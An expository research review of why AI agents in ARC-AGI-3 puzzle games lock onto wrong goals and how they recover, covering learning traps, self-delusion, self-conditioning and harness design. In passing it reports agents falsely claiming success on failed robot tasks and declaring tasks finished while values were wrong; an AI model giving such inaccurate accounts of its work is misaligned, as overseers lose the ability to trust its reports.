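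Lee and colleagues tested whether learners stuck on a wrong rule recover when the environment changes. Their 214 participants learned about friendly and dangerous bees, and half of them saw outcomes only for the bees they approached. After 64 trials, the researchers changed which bees were dangerous without telling anyone. For example, the dangerous bees might change from two-legged bees with single wings to two-legged bees with double wings. A learner who avoided all two-legged bees would see no difference. Of the 21 learners in this position, 19 still used their old rule after another 96 trials, and none of the 21 noticed the change.

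In a second experiment, the researchers warned 102 new participants that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning did not help those whose rule kept them away from the affected bees. Of this group, 93% were still using a one-feature rule at the end, and only one person noticed the change. The warning did help people who had already learned the correct two-feature rule, probably because they were still approaching some of the bees that changed.

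The objection is partly right, because a change can expose a false rule if it affects something the learner still approaches. Among the unwarned learners whose one-feature rule left them exposed to the change, 67% noticed it and most abandoned their rule, but most had not found the correct new rule by the end.

Changing levels are even less reliable in ARC-AGI-3, because a player must finish one level to reach the next. An agent locked onto a wrong goal on the first level will keep seeing that level. New levels can help an agent that has won for the wrong reason, but only if it treats its next failure as evidence against its theory. On ka59, the second level exposed Opus 4.7's false rule, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

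Watching someone else succeed does not always free a trapped learner either. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), trapped learners watched a partner who was using the best rule. This helped a significant number escape, but most stayed trapped. The main difficulty was working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices.

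Telling learners how much they were missing worked better. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fewer learners fell into the trap, and more learned the correct rule, when they often saw how their earnings compared with the best possible total. Without that comparison, a beekeeper who avoids every two-legged bee has no sign that anything is wrong, because the rule still earns 8 of the 12 points available in each block of 16 trials. A player of ARC-AGI-3 already has such a sign when the level count stays at zero.

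## How an agent's own past actions become misleading evidence

An agent can also settle on a wrong goal without any feedback from the environment. Suppose a language-model agent has no information about what counts as success in the small game and happens to walk towards a yellow dot. On the next turn, its input includes that move. In the text it was trained on, people who walk towards something usually want it, so the agent treats the move as a sign that dots matter and walks towards another one. After ten such moves, the transcript resembles that of a player with a good reason to collect dots, although nothing on the board has indicated that dots matter.

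In the wrong-goal loop described earlier, the agent's actions kept it from seeing the evidence that mattered. The loop in this section depends on the agent's record of its own past actions, and would work the same way even if the agent couldn't see the board.

### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives this error mathematically. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Recordings of the expert show only which box was opened and what was inside, so a model trained on them learns that the opened box always contains the prize. That is true when the expert chooses, but when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, which is wrong half the time.

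When a model learns by imitating an expert, the expert's actions are evidence of what the expert knew, because that knowledge caused them. The model then treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even though no such knowledge caused them. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The same error can affect beliefs about goals. Suppose a model has learned from players who knew their goal. Players heading for the frame moved left 90% of the time, and players heading for the tile moved left 20% of the time. The model now has to play without knowing which goal is right, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It moves left, and then interprets the move as if an informed player had made it:

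P(frame | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

| Times the model has moved left | Its belief in the frame | Chance that it moves left next | Correct belief in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 87% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 89% | 0.50 |

Each move to the left strengthens the model's belief that its goal is on the left, which makes another move to the left more likely. If the model had happened to start by moving right, it would have drifted towards the tile instead. Because it draws every move from its own predictions, it plays like someone who chose a goal by coin toss and then pursued it. Without feedback, it eventually becomes almost certain of one goal, which is the wrong one half the time.

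### The correct rule

Ortega and colleagues show that the model should treat its own action as an intervention, meaning an action set from outside the process that normally produces it. An intervention is not evidence about the action's usual causes, so the belief in the frame should stay at 0.5 however often the model moves left. The model should learn only from the action's effects, applying Bayes' rule as before by multiplying its old belief in a goal by the probability of the result given that goal and that action.

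The deluded model also multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability of the action given that goal. This extra factor can outweigh real evidence. Suppose that after two moves to the left, the model receives an observation that is four times as likely if the goal is the tile as if it is the frame. Its belief in the frame should fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but the deluded model's belief falls only from 0.95 to 0.84. The observation would have to be more than 20 times as likely under the tile to bring the deluded model's belief in the frame from 0.95 to below 0.5.

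An agent can become more confident in a wrong choice even when that choice fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model that imitates an expert choosing among five options. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best option pays off 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence of which option was best, it settled on a wrong option in two of three runs. In one, it chose the same wrong option in 19 of 20 rounds, although that option paid off only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions instead, it was mostly choosing the best option by the end of all three runs.

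Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains them. Choosing an option is six times as likely if that option is the best, and failing with it is a third as likely. A model that counts both the choice and the failure as evidence therefore doubles the option's odds, relative to each alternative, every time it chooses that option and fails. It should count only the failure, which would cut those odds to a third.

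An agent's past actions are sometimes real evidence. If it made a move for a good reason but has since lost access to that reason, the move may be the only remaining evidence of the information it had. This can happen when a harness keeps a model's moves but discards its reasoning. The derivation applies when the agent still has all the useful information it had when it made the move.

The error also matters less in an informative environment, where good evidence soon outweighs it. Ortega and colleagues expect it to do the most harm when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more. An ARC-AGI-3 level gives an agent plenty of information about how objects behave, but very little direct evidence about the goal.

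Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a training method they call counterfactual teaching. The model plays while an expert who knows the goal watches. At each step, the model predicts the expert's move, then makes its own, and play continues from the model's move. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalizes the model for giving that move a low probability. Because the training histories contain the model's own uninformed moves, it learns that those moves don't reveal the goal. The model can learn to predict observations by training on what actually happens, which the researchers call factual teaching.

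Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to the model's moves. If the model departs from a recorded game, the recording doesn't show how the expert would have responded. Switching to another recording that contains the model's move doesn't solve the problem, because the expert may have had a different goal in that game. So more recordings don't help by themselves, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Most of what a language model first learns comes from such recordings, namely text that people wrote for reasons the model can't observe.

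### Models that trust their own answers

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weight a model gives its own earlier choice. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it change its answer. They sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, but it changed its answer only 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. A visible answer also raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

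In a version with very easy questions, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model rejected it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying.

These results only partly fit the derivation. A model that confuses its own choices with other people's should give both the same weight. But the bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to another model, even though another model's answer could be real evidence. They suggest that models have a drive to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Either way, the agent becomes more confident without learning anything.

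When told that another model had given the opposite answer, Gemma changed its own answer 39.2% of the time if that answer was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. With the answer hidden, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. The same model can therefore be too easily swayed by disagreement and still be stubborn without it. An agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has nobody to disagree with it, so it doesn't get this correction.

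### Models that continue their own mistakes

An agent's record of its past actions can also make it less competent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary in which each word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

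To find out whether this decline came from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones. They varied the share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

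Their explanation resembles the derivation, but it concerns the author's competence rather than the author's goal. A long list of wrong sums probably comes from a careless author, and a model trained to continue text may continue as that author would. The experiment shows that errors in the history cause further errors, but not that they do so for this reason.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation.

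Telling models to check their earlier totals was less effective. It helped the Gemma models at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new errors while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, because the latest total contains everything it needs for the next sum. In an unfamiliar game, however, dropping old turns may remove the only evidence against the agent's goal.

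Studies of agents report similar patterns, although the causes are less clear. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that a step is roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the step before it was wrong. In *DeLoop* (2026), 59.5% of runs with a loop of repeated actions fail, compared with 33.4% of other runs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the agent's record of its past actions, because an error can also leave the agent in a worse position, and a difficult task can cause both loops and failures.

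Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, isolated the effect of the record of past actions in six small models. Each model had to choose among four possible commands, one of which was bound to fail. On average, the models gave that command a probability of 0.06 before trying it and 0.54 after the record showed the command and its error message. About 83% of the effect came from having the command's exact wording in the context, regardless of the response. This points to copying more than to a mistaken inference about a goal. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in frontier models.

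### Whether reinforcement learning removes the error

The derivation applies most directly to models that learn by imitation. A reinforcement learning agent learns what results its actions produce, and standard methods already treat those actions as interventions. Its training data also include many uninformed moves that achieved nothing, so it has no reason to learn that its own moves are evidence of the goal.

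Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion. They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. A small model learned from recordings of experts who knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. It could not learn the changing part, but it learned that the lock opens once a player has set the last switches. Further training on its own games, including its failures, taught it not to trust its guesses. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on the researchers' measure. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't know the code.

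Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about future actions, in which a model chooses its next move as if someone less competent were going to make the remaining ones. In a three-round card game, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and one who starts with a diamond wins only by playing diamonds throughout. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that imitates these winners will usually start with a heart too, although it could guarantee a win by playing three diamonds. An agent with this problem might reject the right goal because reaching it takes several good moves in a row. They prove that repeated retraining on successful play eventually removes this error, but only for simplified problems.

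Current language-model agents learn in both ways, first from human writing, in which actions do reveal goals, and later from their own outputs. Whether the later training corrects the error in an unfamiliar game probably depends on which tasks it covered. If nearly all of them came with a stated goal, the model had little practice at acting without one. Imitation can also bring the error back, for example if a model learns from a stronger one that had information the learner can't see.

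The Qwen3 thinking models did not repeat the errors in their history, but in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, still favoured its own earlier answers when it could see them. A frontier agent could plausibly lock onto a wrong goal by misreading its own moves, but neither experiment asked a model to infer a goal, so they do not show how often this happens.

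### When a correct belief doesn't change the action

Correcting an agent's belief might not change what it does. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what models appeared to know about a game with how they played it. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-player games, a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the repeated games, the model saw the full history and had to work out its opponent's strategy.

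The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information about the game from a model's hidden states, and also asked the model for the same information in words. The probes were more accurate in four of five tests, so a model's account of its beliefs can leave out information it has.

At first, these internal beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but by round 10 of the repeated games, the correlation between their changes and the Bayesian updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's later updates were also too small. In round 15, a probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden states more easily than the moves in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues did not measure how much each move influenced Llama's decisions. But if a model also relies more on what it represents most clearly, an early impression could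 outlast better evidence from the middle of a game.

The model played much worse than its internal beliefs would have allowed. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the belief that the probe found would have earned more than the model's actual play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and play with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34, while the best response to its internal belief would have scored about 97.

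A probe can find information that a model contains but doesn't use, so this doesn't prove that Llama knew the right move and ignored it. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed when there were two possible actions but reappeared when there were three.

Part of the gap came from a preference for whichever action was labeled "A". A bias like this could reinforce the loop. If players with a particular goal would usually choose A, a model that chooses A because of its label may later treat its own choices as evidence for that goal.

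### Why the agent still needs its record

Hiding an agent's past actions would stop it from misreading them but make their results hard to interpret. For example, an agent that doesn't know it has just cleared the last dot can learn little from a level count of zero. Under the correct rule, the agent therefore remembers both what it did and what happened, but doesn't treat the fact that it chose an action as evidence.

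Deleting a failed attempt from the context can also make the agent repeat it. Yang recommended in 2026 that agents retry from a clean context, after estimating that errors were about seven times as likely when the failed attempt stayed in the context. When Gumaan tried this with the small models, they repeated the exact failed command 2.6 times as often and were no more successful. The clean context was the same one that had led to the failure, so it tended to produce the same action. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the measured effect.

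Conversations with people show a similar trade-off. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models often did just as well when one-sentence summaries replaced their earlier replies. In one conversation, a user received code for displaying data one way, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the old method, but didn't make this mistake when its previous code was left out of its input. But deleting the whole conversation made the answers much worse. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that removing a model's replies helps less when the next request depends more on them. Removing past actions would probably help less in a game for the same reason, since nearly every turn depends on earlier ones.

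An agent taking over a task can do better with an accurate record of an earlier mistake than with a record that hides it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, interrupted agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a task, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When the researchers kept the error in the record and added a note with the correct value, the new agent got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful information. When they rewrote the record as if the earlier agent had entered the correct value, the figure fell from 50% to 44%. The new agent may have assumed that item was finished, although the wrong value was still in place, but the researchers leave the cause open.

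The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of truth, since the note and the rewritten entry also differed in position and apparent author. But false records of success also arise without editing. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of these, at least one value was wrong although the agent's record included confirmation that it had been set. For the dot collector, a useful record would include both the moves that cleared the dots and the fact that the level did not end.

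## What recovery consists of and how often it happens

An agent recovers from a wrong goal when it drops that goal, adopts a better goal and can still achieve it. For an agent that has cleared every yellow dot and finds the level unfinished, this takes five steps, and failing at any of them keeps it stuck.

| Step | What the dot collector has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the mismatch | See that the dots are gone and the level count is still zero | It explains the zero away, for example as a delay |
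| Find the cause | Conclude that the goal is wrong | It blames the order in which it took the dots |
| Retract | Drop the goal and whatever it concluded from it | It still ignores the red frame, because the frame holds no dots |
| Form a better goal | Consider entering the frame | It thinks only of other things to do with dots |
| Reach the better goal | Open the bar and walk to the frame | It runs out of moves, or is wrong about where it stands |

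Most of the evidence on the individual steps of recovery comes from agents that knew their goal but were wrong about something else, so it is better evidence of where recovery fails than of how often agents recover from a wrong goal.

### Noticing a problem and finding its cause

Agents often notice something odd and then decide it is normal. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot arm on 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, the agent had to put cubes into a box with a nearly invisible lid. On this task and another where the failure was hard to see, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model had noticed an anomaly and explained it away. For example, Opus found that the gripper kept stopping early, concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, and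 let go.

An agent can even overlook instructions that contradict the goal it has assumed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent told to put a block in a bowl of a different colour. It assumed the more common task of matching colours and put a red block in a red bowl.

Finding the cause seems harder than noticing the problem. Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts at eight tasks, gave fresh agents one retry each, and told some agents more than others about what had gone wrong.

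| What the agent learned about the failure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt had failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also how far the result was from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

The samples are small (14 to 18 failed attempts per model, each retried twice), but all three models recovered much more often when they learned the cause, and Opus then needed no help with the repair. When Opus and GPT-6 Astra missed the cause, they attributed the failure to a slip in their movements in 51% of attempts and adjusted the speed, force or distance. In one task, a card with a weight hidden in one end tips off a shelf if the heavy end comes out first. After failing that way, these two models slid the heavy end out first again in 10 of 11 retries.

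An agent can also reject a correct goal. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a play of cn04 in which the model correctly identified the goal as fitting all the pieces together. It wrote a program to search for a suitable arrangement, but the program left out the offset of one piece and found no solution. The model then rejected the goal, although a correct search finds four solutions.

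### Retracting the goal and what followed from it

Dropping a goal doesn't remove the conclusions that an agent drew from it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how leftover conclusions affect accuracy in models that stored facts, some of them wrong, along with conclusions based on those facts. When the researchers corrected a fact but left the outdated conclusion in memory, the models answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly. When the researchers also removed the conclusion, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

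An agent shouldn't discard everything connected with its mistake, though. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong. In the small game, an agent that gives up on the dots should still remember that the white tile opens the bar.

When one reason for a choice is withdrawn, small models often abandon the choice even if another reason still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when someone else had the highest score, but correctly kept B only 46.7% of the time when B had the highest score. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the latter figure to 74.5%.

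A correction can also be partial or temporary. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent was in a kitchen with an empty pot, but its memory said it was in a bathroom and the pot contained something unknown. The next update corrected the room but not the pot, and the mistake about the room later came back.

Written notes can preserve a false belief for as long as the agent has no reason to test it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. The agents kept notes and rarely deleted anything. One had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock. It eventually tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and later discovered that throwing the rock produced more blocks. In later tests, removing a false belief from the agents' notes improved their performance.

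### Acting on a better goal

An agent may find the right idea and not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that agents in grid worlds often represented the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour showed. An agent may also act on the right idea for a while and then abandon it, as Opus 4.7 did on ar25.

An agent may also have to repair what it disturbed earlier. The robot agents often undid a finished step by accident, for example by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. This happened in about a third of Opus 5.5's attempts and half of GPT-6 Astra's. Depending on the model, agents restored everything they had undone in only 10% to 32% of these attempts. Once they considered a step finished, they seldom checked it again.

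One way to repair the damage is to go back to an earlier state. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied this in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. They took a successful run, stopped it partway and had the agent make a mistake. They counted the agent as recovered if it returned to the screen it had left and the remaining actions of the successful run still completed the task from there. Replaying those actions exposes differences that a screenshot would not show, such as a changed settings file.

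When the researchers let the agents carry on without mentioning the mistake, the agents rarely went back. Given at most two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to the earlier state in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 18%. Given up to ten steps, the rates fell to 6% and 5%. Part of this drop may come from how recovery is defined, since an agent that fixes its mistake and then moves on with the task is no longer in the earlier state. Asking the agents to go back raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average.

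An agent that returns to the wrong state may act as if it had reached the right one. In the full tasks, after each attempt to go back, the software told the agent that the environment had been recovered, which wasn't always true. One agent had to change the font of a document. The list of fonts should have been open, but a terminal window covered it, and the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman anyway. Another had to select some text and align it. The mouse pointer happened to be over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without selecting any text.

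The misleading message, which the screen contradicted, explains part of this behaviour. When the agents attempted to go back, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on full tasks rose from 38.8% to 41.6%, while that of EvoCUA-32B, which hardly ever managed to return, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are within the variation between runs. Going back is easier in ARC-AGI-3 because a reset restores the level exactly, which many real environments don't allow.

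### What people and models corrected while playing

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* gives the most detailed record of how players of ARC-AGI-3 correct themselves. The researchers paid people to play the public games while thinking aloud. They analysed 144 winning plays by 64 people and compared them with 250 published plays by language models. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of its labels.

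The people stated 15 firm conclusions that contradicted the game's rules, and later corrected 11 of them (73%). One player of cn04 believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough. The models reached 593 wrong conclusions and corrected 451 (76%).

This doesn't mean that models make far more mistakes than people. Models' mistakes are easier to find because models write their beliefs down in reasoning, code and notes, while people leave much of their thinking unsaid.

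The study can't show how often players recover from a wrong goal. Its correction rates come only from successful plays: all 144 by people and 119 by models with elaborate harnesses. A player who never corrects a wrong goal usually can't finish the level, so the sample leaves out the players most likely to have locked onto one. The 4 human and 142 model conclusions with no recorded correction evidently didn't stop the player from winning. The conclusions also concern the games' rules in general, not just the goal.

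When successful players had not worked out the goal, people named at least one possible goal on 36 of 57 occasions, and models did so on 79 of 83. The models may therefore be quicker to test a goal or to settle on one, or they may just write down more of what they are considering.

Humans and models drew analogies to familiar things about equally often, in 37 of the 144 human plays (26%) and 26 of the 119 model plays (22%). One player of bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared lf52 to peg solitaire. Mistaking a new game for an old one contributed to the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but these winning players also used analogies, so analogies themselves are probably not the main problem.

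Of the actions people took to learn something, 41% explored an unfamiliar situation without a hypothesis, compared with 11% for models. Such exploration could help an agent with a wrong goal, because it can lead the agent to places it would have no reason to visit in pursuit of that goal. However, another 36% of the models' information-gathering actions combined several purposes, possibly including this one, so the real difference may be smaller.

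Players can also abandon a correct belief. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only its own notes, it later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, it abandoned 4 of 132, though the two sets of records are not fully comparable.

### Plays that ended without recovery

The best evidence on failed plays comes from Aioanei and colleagues, who entered the ARC Prize competition with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They selected 109 plays that had stopped on a level, nearly always one that the model had completed in another play. Frontier models with access to the games' source code judged what had gone wrong. The most common main cause, in 38 plays, was a wrong theory of the level. In 13, the model had found the right idea and abandoned it. In 20, it had a plan but the run ended before it could carry the plan out.

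The readers also examined how the model handled evidence in 50 of these plays. In 32 of them it continued despite contrary evidence in its context, and in 31 it stated a new rule after a failure. At least 13 plays must have included both, so a model that ignores evidence at one point may well revise its theory at another.

The readers were less consistent about whether the model had tested its rules before relying on them. When they read 32 of the plays again, they found a proper test in 21, compared with 8 the first time. The researchers also favoured serious failures when choosing these plays, so the counts don't give rates for failed plays in general.

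### People and a model on ls20

In ls20, the player has to reach a goal that opens only when a figure called the key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Certain floor tiles change the key. Aioanei and colleagues replayed seven human recordings and four model plays in the game's own software to see what each player had touched. In six of the human recordings, the player finished all seven levels. The four model plays ended on levels 4, 5, 5 and 6.

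The model noticed the important objects but didn't always use them. At the start of level 3, it mentioned the new colour-changing tile in all four plays, but in three of them it still walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. On level 1, where the key needs only one turn, the model turned it five times in one play and nine times in another because it mistook a matching key for a completed level.

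Players also differed in what they did once the key matched. In one human play, the person stepped back onto the turning tile, which undid the match but showed them again what the tile does. In one model play, the model believed it had collected the tile and walked straight to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened whether or not the model was right about the tile, so reaching it did not correct the false belief. The model corrected it several replies later.

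Aioanei and colleagues use the term "momentum" for a player's tendency to keep investigating something unexplained even when the way to the goal is open. People turned the key again before going to the goal in 9 of 18 plays, and the model did in 1 of 4. But 7 of those 9 plays used an older version of the game with a different starting position. In the current version, people did it in 2 of 7 plays, about the same share as the model. The recordings don't show why people stepped back onto the tile, so momentum remains a hypothesis.

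### Why one failed run proves little

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail once and succeed the next time from the same position. To measure how often this happens, Aioanei and colleagues restored the board and the conversation at four points in failed plays and let the model continue ten times from each. Without any help, it completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. The original plays had failed after using 82,000 to 127,000 tokens on the level, while the continuations were limited to 50,000 or 60,000.

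If a model succeeds about half the time from some position, a single failure there is almost no evidence of what it can do. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. Ten in a row would happen only about once in 600 tries at that success rate, but about once in 18 if the model succeeded a quarter of the time. From another position, on the second level of lf52, only 1 of 20 continuations succeeded, which is much better evidence of a real difficulty than any single failed run.

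Some of the 19 successes may not be recoveries. The researchers picked moments when a colour had appeared and vanished between two pictures the model saw. At those moments, the model may not yet have settled on the theory that later made it fail the level, in which case a continuation could succeed by never adopting that theory.

A remedy that does nothing can also look effective by chance. It would seem to work about half the time if tried once at one of the four points. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) therefore compares its repairs with a plain retry from the same checkpoint, which rescued 16% of failed runs.

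Xie and colleagues used a similar comparison to separate learning from luck. On tasks where the scene resets, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt 45% of the time. After three attempts, 62% of tasks were complete when a fresh agent made each retry, and 86% when the same agent continued and remembered its failures. Frontier models can thus learn from a failed attempt, at least when an evaluator tells them that it failed, but a player of ARC-AGI-3 who has cleared the dots is not told this.

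### Facts, advice and training to check

Failed plays often contain the evidence needed to correct them, but advising a model to check its evidence did not help in a test by Aioanei and colleagues. At five points where the model had misread or overlooked something, they gave it either five sentences of advice on checking or a computed note that stated the missed fact. The model's next step agreed with that of a successful play in 54 of 80 replies with the note and 18 of 80 with the advice, which was no better than with no help.

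Opus 5.5 responded similarly on the robot tasks where failure was hard to see. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13% when it was told to verify every condition of the goal, and to 88% when it was told the cause of the failure.

Improving an agent's next step doesn't necessarily improve its final score. Aioanei and colleagues combined their notes with other aids, such as suggested test actions and a reset that the model could request. They played the 25 public games 39 times with this package and 39 times without it. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without it, a difference well within chance. Adding a computed summary of the game to every turn didn't help either, and it took up space that the model needed for its own history.

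A more selective hint worked in one game but not in others, because supplying a missing fact helps only if its absence is what holds the model back. When a colour had appeared and vanished between two pictures, the software told the model about it. At one point in vc33, where the model had overlooked such a colour in the original play, the hint raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20. At three points in other games, the model nearly always mentioned the hint, but it completed the level in 14 of 30 continuations both with and without it.

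The researchers also fine-tuned the model to check its rules, using 736 replies rewritten to include checks. They then had the original and trained versions play 30 new games. Among replies that defined a rule in code, 18% of the original's and 82% of the trained version's checked the rule against the record of play. But the trained version completed fewer levels, 55 compared with the original's 141.

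Checking may not have caused the decline, because the typical reply also became more than three times as long, and both versions played under the same time limit. The training also left out cases where it would have been better to skip the check and make a move, since every example contained a check.

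## Agent designs that help or hinder recovery

Advising the models in these tests to check the evidence helped them little, and training one of them to check made it worse. Changing the harness, the software around the model, has had much larger effects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has scored from 13% to about 99% on the same 25 public games, depending on the harness.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better recovery. An agent may score higher because it drops wrong goals sooner, but also because it forms fewer of them or wastes fewer moves once it has the right one. Most of the researchers who built these agents measured only the score, so each design's effect on recovery has to be inferred from how the design works.

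### How scores rose after the launch

ARC Prize runs its official tests with a minimal harness that lets a model carry forward only what it writes down. The best scores under these conditions rose quickly during 2026. The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the June figure from sethkarten, *Continual Harness*. The August figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

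| Date (2026) | Best-scoring model | Score with the minimal harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| End of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Mid-August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Faisal does not say which test set was used for the December results, but the foundation normally tests commercial models on the semi-private games. The results also include scores with a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it.

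### Keeping the agent's past reasoning

OpenAI tested the effect of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways the harness removed information from the model's context. The harness deleted the private reasoning the model produced before each move, so the model could still see its earlier moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

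Under that limit, the model's input can hold at most its last 42 boards, because a full board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and each takes up at least one character. If the dot collector clears the last dot on move 60 and the level doesn't end, this evidence will disappear from the input soon after move 100 unless the agent has copied it into a later note. Without such a note, the agent could reset the level and collect the dots again, with no record in its input that it had already tried.

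OpenAI kept the reasoning and swapped the deletion for compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

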